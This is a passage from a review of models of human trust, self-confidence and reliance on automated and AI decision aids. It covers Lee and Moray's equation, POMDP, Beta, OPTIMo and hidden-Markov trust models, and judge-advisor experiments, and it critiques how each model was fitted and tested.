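Gao and Lee tested the model on data from Katrina See's 2002 thesis. Twenty-four people ran a newer version of the juice plant in four-minute trials, trying to produce as much as possible without burning the juice or having to recycle it. After a day of training, they spent two days on trials that began without faults and then had increasingly large ones. The faults were in the automatic controls on one day and in the manual controls on the other. Half the participants heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise. The two sounds and the two orders of faults made four conditions.

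The simulation of 100 operators explained 74% to 79% of the variance in how much time people spent in automatic control. The model also reproduced how the ratings changed over time, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 for average trust and 0.47 to 0.86 for average self-confidence. The correlation of 0.47 was largely due to one participant, whose self-confidence collapsed when a fault began.

These figures show that the model can describe the data. They are weaker evidence that it can predict, because Gao and Lee chose some settings by searching for values that fitted the same data. They took s from Lee and Moray's earlier work, but considered the fit when choosing b₁ (2 with the sound and 10 with the noise), the noise level and the threshold. They say that a good fit is not a sufficient test and call for data from other tasks.

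The results were more informative when they changed only one setting. They report the following for the condition with the meaningful sound and manual faults first.

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Chosen settings | 79% |
| No delay in trust or self-confidence (s = 1) | 77% |
| Trust and self-confidence ignore new information (s = 0) | 38% |
| Display that conveys almost nothing (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
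| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |

The threshold matters most, because without it the simulated operators kept switching back and forth, whereas See's participants usually spent a whole trial in one kind of control. The delay, which distinguishes trust from belief, added only two percentage points to the variance explained in this condition. When s is 1, trust is just the operator's current belief about the automation plus noise, and the model still explains 77% of the variance. This lends little support to Adams's view that trust is more than a combination of confidence judgements, though the comparison is a rough test because Gao and Lee did not search again for the best values of the other settings.

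### Using an aid that one trusts less

Several experiments have found that people rely on aids they trust less than themselves. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave participants a signal detection task (telling signals from noise) and an alarm system that was either better or worse at it than they were. According to Williams and colleagues, participants relied on the system even though they trusted it less than themselves. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Rani, Sinclair and Case (2000), which suggested that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. If only the difference between trust and self-confidence mattered, these operators should be undecided.

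In the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) argues that the alarm experiment reflects differences between individuals and shows only that the hypothesis is an imperfect predictor. Patton's own first experiment gives some support to both sides. In a simulated warehouse, about 150 undergraduates had to match package barcodes while also sending off each delivery truck within three seconds of its becoming full. An optional alert told them when to send the truck, but it was wrong for two trucks in every 15. After trying the job with and without the alert, participants chose whether to have it on for the next round, once for an easy version of the barcode task and once for a hard one.

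The difference between participants' self-confidence and trust ratings predicted whether they turned the alert on. Those who never turned it on had much more self-confidence than trust. The gap was smaller among those who turned it on once and smallest among those who turned it on both times. Yet between 55% and 60% of participants turned it on in each round, even though self-confidence averaged about 6.4 out of 10 and trust only about 5.4. This result is consistent with the loose version of the hypothesis but not the strict one.

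Two things limit what this result shows. Averages can hide differences between users who trusted the alert slightly more than themselves and non-users who trusted it far less. Participants also gave their ratings after the round for which they had chosen whether to use the alert, so using it may have raised their trust in it, rather than trust leading them to use it.

Still, people can have a good reason to accept help from an aid they think is worse than themselves. With the alert on, participants could watch the truck themselves, notice the alert and decide when to press the button. When a person can combine two sources, the weaker one deserves some weight, as the log-odds sum shows. Choosing the better of the two makes sense for a pump that either a person or a controller must run, but not for an alarm that adds to what a person already sees. In both the warehouse and the detection task,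 the aid added to what people could see, which may be why the strict hypothesis did badly there.

Operators may also rely on automation to save effort, handing over a job they could do better themselves because they have something else to do. In the warehouse experiment, the hard version of the barcode task made people worse at both jobs, but it changed neither their self-confidence in sending the trucks nor how often they chose the alert. But in Patton's later experiments, in which participants looked for hostile ships, use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels, and how demanding participants found the task affected their choice. Neither trust minus self-confidence nor Gao and Lee's model has a term for workload.

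Supporting evidence can also be weaker than it looks. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports an experiment in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with optional help from a recognition system. Those who thought well of the system's abilities gained more from it. The paper notes that this agrees with the hypothesis, but that the experiment did not measure trust itself and that participants answered its questions only at the end, when experience with the system could have shaped their answers. A high opinion of a system's abilities is a belief, which may improve decisions even without an attitude of trust.

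Trust may also follow an aid's performance less closely than the equations require. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the aid's reliability changed between blocks of trials, and participants received immediate feedback on every answer. Their performance followed the aid's reliability. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability, but afterwards it fell in both groups and did not follow the changes. In Gao and Lee's model, trust could behave like this only if people could hardly observe the aid's capability, which seems unlikely given the feedback.

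### Four combinations of trust and self-confidence

Subtracting self-confidence from trust treats a person with high levels of both the same as a person with low levels of both. Williams and colleagues built a model that represents the two separately and lets each affect the other. It places a person in one of four states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. After each trial, the person may move to another state, with a probability that depends on the current state and what just happened. Each state also has a probability that the person will rely on the aid and a probability that they will report high self-confidence. An observer cannot see the state directly but can infer the likely one from the person's choices and reports. Engineers call this type of model a partially observable Markov decision process. The full version also includes a reward for each outcome,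 which Williams and colleagues left out because they were not yet trying to choose the best action for the aid.

Williams and colleagues collected data with an online game in which players used a mouse to steer a penguin home around six obstacles as fast as possible. Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", which multiplied their mouse movements by a fixed number between 0.7 and 1.5. It could help a player who oversteered and hinder one who didn't, and at a setting of 1.0 it did nothing. The setting changed after the fifth round. After every round, players rated their trust and their self-confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers removed 27 of the 367 participants because they seemed to have dragged the penguin across the screen without trying to avoid the obstacles.

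Three things could affect how a player moved between states: whether collisions had decreased, stayed the same or increased; whether the round had taken less or more time than the last one; and whether the assistant's setting was low, middle or high. For each of the 18 combinations, the model has a probability of high trust and a probability of high self-confidence in the next round, starting from each of the four states, which makes 144 numbers. Eight more describe the starting state, reliance and the self-reports. Williams and colleagues chose these 152 numbers to make the players' choices and self-confidence ratings as probable as possible. They left the trust ratings out of this step to use them as a check.

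The model estimates that 81% of players began with high trust and 61% with low self-confidence. It gives these probabilities of turning the assistant on:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

Among players with high self-confidence, reliance on the automation depends almost entirely on trust, but among those with low self-confidence, trust makes no difference. The difference rule fails most clearly for people with high trust and low self-confidence. It predicts that they will use the automation most, but the model puts their chance of using it at about 50%. The rule also doesn't explain the 89% reliance among people who are high in both. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who doubt themselves may behave less predictably.

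There is reason to doubt the left-hand column, however. When Williams and colleagues sorted the rounds by the players' own ratings, without the model, reliance was high when trust was high and low when trust was low. Self-confidence had a modest effect. At low trust, players with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant than those with high self-confidence. The coin toss appears only in the states that the model inferred. And since the two states with low self-confidence lead to nearly the same choices and self-reports, a player's behaviour in a single round barely helps to tell them apart, and only the pattern of moves between states can separate them.

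### How players moved between states

In the model, players with low trust and high self-confidence have at least an 85% chance of still having low trust in the next round, whatever happened in the current one. They turn the assistant on only a tenth of the time, so they learn little about it. The same thing happens in Gao and Lee's model of an aid that operators can't observe while it is off, and it fits Lee and See's view that distrust can sustain itself.

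When confident players succeeded, with fewer collisions and a faster time, they had at least a 93% chance of staying confident and at least a 93% chance of keeping their level of trust, whether high or low. For players with low trust and low self-confidence, the effect of success depended on the assistant's setting. At the low setting, they had a 99.8% chance of gaining trust while remaining unsure of themselves, which Williams and colleagues interpret as players crediting the assistant. At the middle setting, they had a 98% chance of remaining distrustful.

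The results after failure were odder. If a round was worse in both respects, players with low trust and low self-confidence had at least a 98% chance of moving to high trust. Williams and colleagues think such players blamed themselves. But at the middle and high settings, players with low self-confidence and high trust had a chance of more than 99% of losing that trust after the same kind of round. At those settings, a player who doubted themselves and kept getting worse would therefore switch between trusting and distrusting the assistant every round. It is hard to believe that anyone's trust changes like that. The two trust states were probably fitted to the irregular choices of unsure players, and the labels "high trust" and "low trust" do not mean much for them. The data were also limited, since 340 players making nine moves each gave an average of only about 42 moves for each combination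 of state and events.

The paper contradicts itself about players who were high in both trust and self-confidence. It says in its discussion that they lose trust after a worse round at the middle and high settings, but in its table of probabilities their chances of keeping it are 94% and 97%.

### Does the model predict better?

Williams and colleagues measured predictions by the area under the curve. For reliance, this is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a round where the player used the assistant than to one where the player did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their model scored 0.72, while predicting reliance from the difference between players' trust and self-confidence ratings scored 0.58. The model's estimates of the hidden states also agreed with the players' ratings better than chance, scoring 0.69 for trust and 0.62 for self-confidence.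 The trust result is more impressive because the model had never used the trust ratings.

A score of 0.58 is poor for a hypothesis that had guided modelling for nearly thirty years, but the new model had two advantages in the comparison. It could use each player's earlier choices and results, and Williams and colleagues scored it on the same 340 players they had used to fit its 152 parameters, while the difference rule had no parameters to fit. They also trained the model on half of the players and tested it on the other half, ten times over. The fit varied by only about 1%, which suggests that the model was not merely memorising individuals.

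The difference rule used only the two ratings and applied one cut-off to all players. Someone who rates everything low may use the assistant as often as someone who rates everything high, and a single cut-off can't allow for other differences in how people use the two scales. Lee and Moray's equation handled such differences with a bias term and also included a term for past use. Williams and colleagues tested neither term, so we still don't know how much of the gap between 0.58 and 0.72 comes from treating trust and self-confidence as separate states and how much comes from using each player's past behaviour.

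## Can trust be inferred from what people do?

Asking people how much they trust an aid interrupts their work. A plant operator can't stop to rate their trust during an emergency, yet an aid that adapts to its user's trust would need an estimate at that moment. Several modellers have therefore treated trust as a latent state and tried to infer it from evidence a computer can collect in the background, such as the aid's past performance or when the person takes over from it.

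### Trust as a ratio of two counts

The simplest of these models needs very little information about the person. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, give each user two counts, α for good experiences with the aid and β for bad ones. The user's expected trust is

trust = α / (α + β)

α grows by a fixed amount called the success gain each time the aid succeeds, and β grows by the failure gain each time it fails. The starting values of α and β represent the user's attitude before the first trial. Researchers call this a Beta model because α and β define a Beta distribution, a standard way of spreading probability between 0 and 1.

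Suppose the moderator starts with counts of 8 and 4, and a success adds 1 to the first while a failure adds 3 to the second. Trust begins at 8/12, or 0.67. One success raises it to 9/13, or 0.69, but one failure lowers it to 8/15, or 0.53, and it then takes six successes to return to 0.67. A failure lowers trust less as the counts grow. After 20 successes from the starting counts, trust is 28/32, or 0.875, and a failure lowers it only to 28/35, or 0.80.

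If both gains were 1, the counts would follow Bayes' rule exactly for someone learning how often an aid is right. The moderator in the example reacts to each failure as if it were three. If r is the share of tasks on which the aid succeeds, trust eventually settles at

(r × success gain) / [r × success gain + (1 − r) × failure gain]

With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the moderator's trust settles at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57.

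There is good support for unequal gains. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) lists the greater effect of failures than successes as one of the two main findings of research on how trust changes. The result goes back to Lee and Moray's juice plant study, and Guo and Yang also estimated a larger failure gain for most of their participants. But when trust is already low, a success can change it more than a failure under the formula, because there is little trust left to lose. With counts of 1 and 9, a success raises trust from 0.10 to 0.18, while a failure lowers it only to 0.08.

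Trust of 0.57 in an aid that is right 80% of the time is not necessarily a mistake, because trust may reflect unease about errors as well as a belief about accuracy. Guo and Yang's data could help separate these, because participants rated both the aid's reliability and their trust in it after every trial, but the model used only the trust ratings.

Those data came from an earlier experiment in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. They had to steer the drones and look for threats in the drones' images, but could see the display for only one task at a time. A detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time warned them of threats.

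To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang fitted the starting counts and gains to that person's ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that, using the other 38 people's data to estimate which values were likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation. When the model received a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Most people's trust settled during the experiment, so repeating a person's last rating might also have worked well, but Guo and Yang compared their model only with two other trust models. The model did badly for four participants who almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did, and for some others whose trust swung up and down throughout.

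The Beta model estimates trust from the aid's successes and failures and a few ratings, not from what people do, such as whether they follow the aid. It also requires each result to be a clear success or failure that the person sees immediately. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) relaxes part of this requirement by updating trust at each step of a task, using a continuous measure of how well the robot is doing.

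### Taking over from a robot

Behaviour plays a larger part in OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek developed at McGill University. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes how the model estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot that does most of the work itself. In the experiment, 21 people supervised a simulated drone that followed boundaries such as a highway or a coastline, and they could take control whenever it strayed. They also pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated their trust after each session.

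OPTIMo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of probabilities that links a hidden quantity to its own past and to things an observer can see. It divides time into short windows, usually of three seconds, and gives a probability to each of 300 levels of trust. In each window it first shifts these probabilities according to the robot's performance:

expected trust = previous trust + bias + a × performance + b × change in performance

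The weights a and b and the bias differ from person to person. OPTIMo then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of trust from what the supervisor did. If the supervisor took over, the levels of trust at which they were likely to do so become more probable. Button presses and ratings narrow the estimate in the same way. People also take over for reasons unrelated to trust, such as to steer the drone towards a new boundary, so the model treats those takeovers separately.

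Xu describes one participant whose trust, according to the fitted weights, rose by 0.0064 in each window of good performance, fell by 0.0118 when the robot began to fail, and fell by 0.0089 in each further window of failure. Half a minute of failure therefore lowered this person's trust by 0.092, more than the 0.064 that half a minute of good performance added. Xu noticed similar attitudes in many other participants.

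The weights for taking over are more surprising. For the same person, when there was no outside reason to take over,

log-odds of taking over = 131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9,887 × change in trust

At a steady trust of 0.8, the log-odds of a takeover are 5.5, a probability of 99.6%. At a steady 0.9 they are −10.2, so the person would almost never take over. But if trust has just fallen from 0.902 to 0.900, the log-odds are 9.6 and the person is almost certain to take over. Under the model, a takeover is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that trust is fairly low or has just dropped slightly. Since a new failure lowers this person's trust by about 0.012, the model predicts a takeover after almost any failure, even from someone with complete trust, so one could predict the takeover from the failure alone.

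Xu fitted the model to each participant's first five sessions and tested it on the last five. For one participant, its predictions of whether the person took over were correct in 72% of the windows. If the person took over in 28% of the windows, always predicting "no takeover" would have been just as accurate. The model's predictions of the person's trust ratings correlated at 0.91 with the actual ratings, but there were only five ratings to predict. The last five sessions also repeated the routes of the first five, so the model was not tested on new people or new tasks.

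When participants repeated a route, they took over about as often as on the first run and reported similar changes in trust with the buttons, but their trust ratings differed clearly between the two runs. This counts against inferring trust from behaviour alone, although takeovers and ratings were related overall, so behaviour does carry some information about trust.

### Three hidden states

OPTIMo still uses ratings to fit its weights. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) fit a hidden Markov model without ratings. In their model, as in Williams and colleagues', people move between a few hidden states.

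The model has three parts. An initial trust model gives the probability of starting in each state, based on the person's background and the first task. A trust dynamics model gives the probability of moving between states, based on the current task, whether the person accepted the advice on the last task, and whether that advice was right. A decision model gives the probability that a person in each state will accept the next piece of advice. Li and colleagues tested versions with two to six states, and three gave the best balance between fit and simplicity.

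They tested the model on 245 online workers, who judged whether people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each worker saw 20 profiles, with details such as age, education and occupation, along with the answer of an aid that was right on 15 of them. Workers gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. They learned straight away whether they had been right.

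Li and colleagues fitted the hidden Markov model to four fifths of the workers and predicted the choices of the rest, repeating this until they had predicted everyone's choices. The model predicted individual choices better than every alternative they tested. Three of the alternatives were standard machine-learning methods: logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a neural network with a memory. Another, which used an explicit equation for trust, sometimes matched the hidden Markov model in predicting how many workers would accept advice, but was significantly worse at predicting individual choices.

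The remaining rival model represented cost-benefit reasoning: a worker estimates the aid's accuracy from its recent record and compares the value of accepting its advice with the value of rejecting it. Suppose the estimate is 75%, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 0.5 in the group with the small penalty and 2 in the group with the large one. Leaving aside the model's allowance for how people distort probabilities, accepting is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 with the small penalty, and rejecting is worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125. With the large penalty, accepting is worth 0.25 and rejecting is worth −1.25.

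Li and colleagues' comparison can't support their conclusion that reliance should be treated as an emotional process, because the cost-benefit model leaves out the worker's own opinion. A worker who is sure that a surgeon earns more than $50,000 has a good reason to reject a verdict of "less", even from an aid that is right 75% of the time. A fairer alternative model would add the worker's evidence to the aid's, as the log-odds sum does. The hidden Markov model could use the details of each profile, which partly stand in for that evidence.

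The experiment also didn't ask workers for an answer before they saw the advice, so it counted mere agreement as acceptance.

Higher stakes made workers' trust states slightly more stable. With the large penalty, the chance of remaining in the same state from one task to the next was 1.6 percentage points higher for low trust, 4.3 for medium trust and 2.6 for high trust. Feedback had larger effects. Workers with high trust who accepted advice were about 15 percentage points more likely to keep that level of trust if the advice turned out to be right than if it was wrong.

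For low trust, the effect was the opposite of what one would expect. Workers in that state were 19 points more likely to stay in it after accepting good advice than after accepting bad advice. It is hard to see why accepting bad advice from an aid would make anyone trust it more. As with some of the states in Williams and colleagues' model, the label probably doesn't describe what the state represents. Li and colleagues chose the labels after fitting the model, ranking the three states as low, medium and high trust by how often people in each accepted advice. The workers never rated their trust, so Li and colleagues had nothing to check the labels against.

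### What each model has to observe

The three models need different evidence, and their tests show different things.

| Model | Evidence | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and Yang | The aid's successes and failures; occasional trust ratings | Trust ratings of people left out of the main fitting, given some of their own ratings |
| Xu | The robot's performance; takeovers; button presses; ratings after sessions | Later sessions with the same people |
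| Li and colleagues | Accepted and rejected advice; feedback; the task and stakes; the person's background | Choices of people left out of the fitting |

Which model looks best can depend on the evidence the models are allowed to use. In Xu's thesis, OPTIMo predicted trust ratings better than Lee and Moray's equation. In Guo and Yang's comparison, OPTIMo did worse than that equation, with an error of 0.139. However, Guo and Yang had removed takeovers from OPTIMo's inputs so that every model would use only the aid's performance. The two studies also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the takeovers improved OPTIMo's predictions.

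Sensors could supply evidence of trust when a person is doing nothing visible. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* studied people who worked with a simulated system that looked for troops in satellite data and was right either 67% or 84% of the time. Participants could choose whether to review the data behind a classification. Physiological signals can be recorded without repeatedly asking people how much they trust the system, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues warn that what the signals mean depends heavily on the task. A racing heart may indicate distrust of the system or a difficult image.

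### When an aid gets better or worse

Guo and Yang assume that an aid's reliability stays constant. Their model counts failures but doesn't record when they happened, so it gives old and recent failures the same weight, which is odd if the aid's reliability has changed.

Suppose two moderators each see 300 verdicts in six blocks of 50. The first moderator's classifier rises in reliability from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, while the second's falls from 100% to 50%. With the same starting counts and gains as before, the first moderator's trust falls to 0.29 after one block and then climbs to 0.50. The second's rises to 0.94 and then falls to 0.50. They end with equal trust, although the first moderator's classifier is now perfect and the second's is right only half the time. A modeller could avoid this by giving older experiences less weight, as Lee and Moray's equation does.

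Two experiments have used this schedule of 300 trials, and people's trust did not follow the aid's reliability in either. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes the earlier one, by Rittenberg and colleagues, in which trust fell in both groups even though one group's aid was improving. People with more self-confidence adjusted their trust more as reliability changed. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggested that they were still using its advice, but the experiment didn't measure reliance directly.

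Holland and colleagues measured reliance in a task where participants judged whether pictures made of small squares were more blue or more orange, with the colours split 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw the aid's advice and could then change their answer. Reliance was the share of disagreements with the aid in which they switched to its answer. The researchers recruited 139 people and analysed 80, after excluding those whose first answers were so inaccurate that they had probably not been trying.

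Trust ratings, which participants gave every ten trials, did not change significantly in either group. Reliance rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group whose aid was improving and fell by about 3 in the group whose aid was getting worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between the groups was.

Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. They also suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. This makes the result puzzling, since people who can't tell that an aid has improved have no obvious reason to follow it more.

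One possible explanation requires no change in the person. Suppose a participant is sure about half of the pictures, and right about 90% of those, and guesses on the rest. They switch to the aid's answer whenever they were guessing and never when they were sure. Out of 100 pictures, an aid that is right half the time will disagree with 25 of their sure answers and 25 of their guesses, so they switch on 50% of disagreements. A perfect aid disagrees only when they are wrong, which is on 5 sure answers and 25 guesses, so they switch on 83% of disagreements.

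The participant has followed the same rule throughout and may not have noticed any improvement. The changes in Holland and colleagues' experiment were much smaller than in this example, and the researchers didn't test this explanation. But the example shows that if a model infers trust directly from the switching rate, its estimate of trust could rise when only the mix of disagreements had changed. To avoid that error, the model would need to account for how sure the person was of each answer.

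### Is the explanation circular?

If researchers call a state "high trust" because people in it usually accept advice, they can't then use high trust to explain the acceptance. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid this problem by not trying to explain reliance. They define trust as observed reliance, arguing that no definite measure of inner trust exists, and say they don't aim to uncover people's mental states. They measure how badly calibrated a team's trust is by how much reward the team loses compared with the best possible decisions.

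This is a clear measure of performance, but its name is misleading. For the moderator who always follows the classifier, it would count all 20 errors in 100 reviews as badly calibrated trust, including the 6 where neither the moderator's own opinion nor the classifier's was correct.

Modellers who want trust to explain reliance can reply that their models predict behaviour they have not yet seen. The trust inferred from a worker's first ten choices can be used to predict the eleventh, and that prediction can be wrong. Li and colleagues went further and tested their model on workers whose data had not been used to fit it, a test that a mere relabelling of past choices could not pass.

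This reply gives good reason to think that something carries over from one choice to the next and changes with feedback, but that something need not be trust. It could be habit, for which Lee and Moray needed a separate term. It could also be low self-confidence, since workers who think they are bad at guessing incomes may repeatedly accept advice without having a high opinion of the aid. People can even rely more on the source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they feared embarrassing themselves in front of the experts.

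Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily solve this. *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 97.6% in predicting when 21 people would accept an aid's suggestions. The model uses how difficult a task seems to calculate the probability that the person will get it right and the probability that the aid will, then compares the expected rewards. This at least separates trust from self-confidence, though what the model calls trust is a belief about the aid's accuracy. Ding and colleagues assessed the model's fit with posterior predictive checks, which test whether a fitted model can reproduce the data. This is easier than predicting the choices of new people or behaviour on a new task.

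A stronger answer to the charge of circularity is to measure trust or belief separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Williams and colleagues did this by keeping trust ratings out of the fitting and using them as a check. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants report on each trial how accurate they think the AI is and how confident they are in themselves. The paper then tests whether these answers predict whether participants hand over a later task. If the answers don't predict this, belief has failed as an explanation, however often people delegate. Questionnaires before and after the experiment also measure trust, which could help show whether trust adds anything to belief as an explanation. However, the questions on each trial bring back the interruptions that latent-state models were supposed to remove, and answering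 them may change how people choose.

An estimate of trust can also be useful for planning even if it actually measures something else, such as habit or nervousness about breakages. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot cleared a table while a person watched and could step in. The robot moved plastic bottles first and touched a wine glass only when its estimate of the person's trust was high enough. People stepped in less often than they did with a robot that ignored trust and might start with the glass. A robot with a fixed rule to leave fragile objects until last might have done just as well without estimating trust.

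## How does confidence in a particular answer affect whether advice is taken?

A moderator whose trust in the classifier stays the same may still follow it on one review and overrule it on the next, because they are more sure of some of their own answers than others. To study this, researchers have to measure self-confidence and advice-taking case by case. The usual method comes from research on how people take advice from one another.

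### Answer, advice, revised answer

In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. In many versions, the judge also reports how sure they are at each stage. Holland and colleagues used this design with their blue and orange pictures. If experimenters instead show the advice together with the question, they don't learn what the participant would have answered without it.

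The simplest score is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the judge changes to the aid's answer. When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure how far the judge moves towards the advice. Someone who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%.

Scores for over-reliance need more care because they can mix following bad advice with making the same mistake independently. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, measure over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person's final answer was also wrong. A moderator who never switches would still score 30%, because the moderator's first answer was wrong on 6 of the 20 reviews that the classifier gets wrong.

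### Why the switch fraction is not enough

As before, the moderator alone gets 70 reviews in 100 right, and the classifier is right in 24 of their 38 disagreements. If the moderator switches on a share a of those 24, and on a share b of the 14 where the classifier is wrong, then

reviews right = 70 + 24a − 14b

One moderator switches on 60% of disagreements, whether the classifier is right or wrong, and gets 70 + 14.4 − 8.4 = 76 reviews right. Another switches on 90% of disagreements when the classifier is right and 20% when it is wrong, and gets 70 + 21.6 − 2.8 = 88.8 right. Overall, the second moderator switches on 64% of disagreements, only slightly more than the first. A model that predicted only how often people rely on the aid would barely distinguish them.

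Trusting the advice more would help the first moderator only a little. If they switched in another 10% of disagreements of both kinds, they would get one more review in 100 right, and if they switched every time, they would get four more right. To do much better, they would have to tell good advice from bad.

The moderator can't see whether they or the classifier is right, so they need clues, such as their self-confidence. In the rational benchmark, the moderator who was sure of half their answers and guessed the rest got 85 right by switching only when guessing. To do better, they would need to know which of the classifier's verdicts to doubt, and its stated confidence could help.

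### Do people switch when they are unsure?

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted whether companies' shares would rise or fall over three days. Each participant read short summaries of 20 companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with analysts. They answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise), and the study measured their self-confidence as the distance from zero. They then saw an AI prediction, described as coming from a model that was right either 51% or 80% of the time, and answered again.

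The table gives the switch fraction, with self-confidence divided at the median.

| | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High self-confidence | 16% | 30% |
| Low self-confidence | 40% | 45% |

People switched more when they were unsure, as they should. But unsure participants accepted advice described as 51% accurate almost as often as advice described as 80% accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the log-odds sum, advice that is right 51% of the time adds only 0.04, which should change almost nobody's mind. Perhaps participants didn't believe the stated accuracies, or felt that any advice was better than their own guess.

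Unsure participants also failed to tell good advice from bad. They accepted 41% of correct advice and 43% of incorrect advice, while confident participants accepted 28% and 21%. Low self-confidence made people switch more often whether the advice was right or wrong. The AI did not show its confidence in each prediction, though this might have helped them choose.

Takayanagi and colleagues argue that controlling people's self-confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%. When the AI was right, unsure participants accepted its advice 41% of the time and confident ones 28%, a relative difference of 48%. When the AI was wrong, confident participants accepted its advice about 52% less often than unsure ones. Both figures compare how often people accepted advice, not how accurate their decisions were, and the experiment did not try to change anyone's self-confidence in order to improve their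 decisions. Achieving both gains would require making people less confident whenever the AI was right and more confident whenever it was wrong, but a designer who knew when the AI was right wouldn't need the person's judgement.

### Estimating an answer that nobody gave

Aids often show their advice straight away, because asking people for their own answer first takes time. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a model for such cases to infer whether a person switched to the advised answer or would have chosen it anyway. In their task, people sorted distorted images into 16 classes such as dog, chair and airplane.

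The model first estimates how likely each person is to classify each image correctly without help:

log-odds of being right = discrimination × ability − difficulty

In the model, each person has an ability, and each image has a difficulty and a discrimination, which sets how much a person's ability matters for that image. The researchers could estimate these numbers because every participant classified some images without the aid, and every image appeared without the aid to some participants. The model assumes that a person who would have been wrong would have been equally likely to pick any of the other 15 classes.

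The model also estimates how sure the person would have been. It adds random noise to their probability of being right and uses two cut-offs to turn the result into low, medium or high self-confidence. The cut-offs and the amount of noise differ between people, because some say "high" more readily than others and some judge their own accuracy better.

Finally, the model compares the estimated answer with the aid's. If the two answers match, the person keeps theirs. If they differ, the person switches to the aid's answer with a probability that depends on their self-confidence, the aid's stated confidence (in four bands) and which of three classifiers they are using. The average participant therefore has 36 switching probabilities, and individuals may differ from these averages.

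Suppose a person would classify an image correctly 60% of the time without help, and the aid recommends the correct class. If they switch to the aid's answer with probability s when they disagree with it, their chance of answering correctly is 0.6 + 0.4s. If such people are right 84% of the time with the aid, s must be 0.6. Measuring their reliance only by how often they agreed with the aid would give 84%.

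The aid's mistakes are even more informative. Without help, this person would pick the aid's wrong class only 0.4/15, or 2.7%, of the time, so anyone who gives that answer has almost certainly switched. This assumes that people's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong classes, but someone who can't make out a distorted dog is probably more likely to guess "cat" than "oven". If the classifier makes the same mistake, the model will count some shared errors as switches.

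### How well did people choose when to switch?

Tejeda and colleagues ran two experiments with online workers. In the first, 60 people classified 256 images each, and the aid's advice appeared beside three quarters of the images. In the second, 75 people classified 192 images each in a judge-advisor design, which showed when they switched answers. The aid shaded the 16 classes, using darker shades for more probable ones. Each participant used one of three versions of the classifier. Version A was less accurate than people on average, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. Participants were not told which version they had, but they saw the correct answer after every image.

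Participants' accuracy with versions A, B and C was 57%, 62% and 68% when the advice came with the image, and 56%, 61% and 65% when it came after a first answer. The researchers found no evidence that the timing mattered. On average, people did better with any version than without one. Even though version A was the weakest of the three, people using it did better than either they or the classifier did alone. Those using B and C did about as well as the classifier alone.

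In both experiments, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the aid was confident and when they had a more accurate version of it. In the first experiment, the researchers used the model to infer this pattern without observing any switches. The switches they observed in the second experiment were similar, though not identical. This comparison of inferred with observed switching is a stronger check than most models of trust have had. The model also reproduced the main trends in answers left out of the fitting, although it somewhat underestimated how much the aid helped.

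The researchers then calculated the best possible policy for people with the same abilities and the same self-confidence. For each combination of self-confidence and stated confidence, the best policy is either to switch every time or never to switch, because each extra switch within a combination changes expected accuracy by the same amount. Participants' policies were less extreme. Compared with policies chosen at random, the average participant's policy ranked at the 97th percentile for version A, the 87th for B and the 92nd for C.

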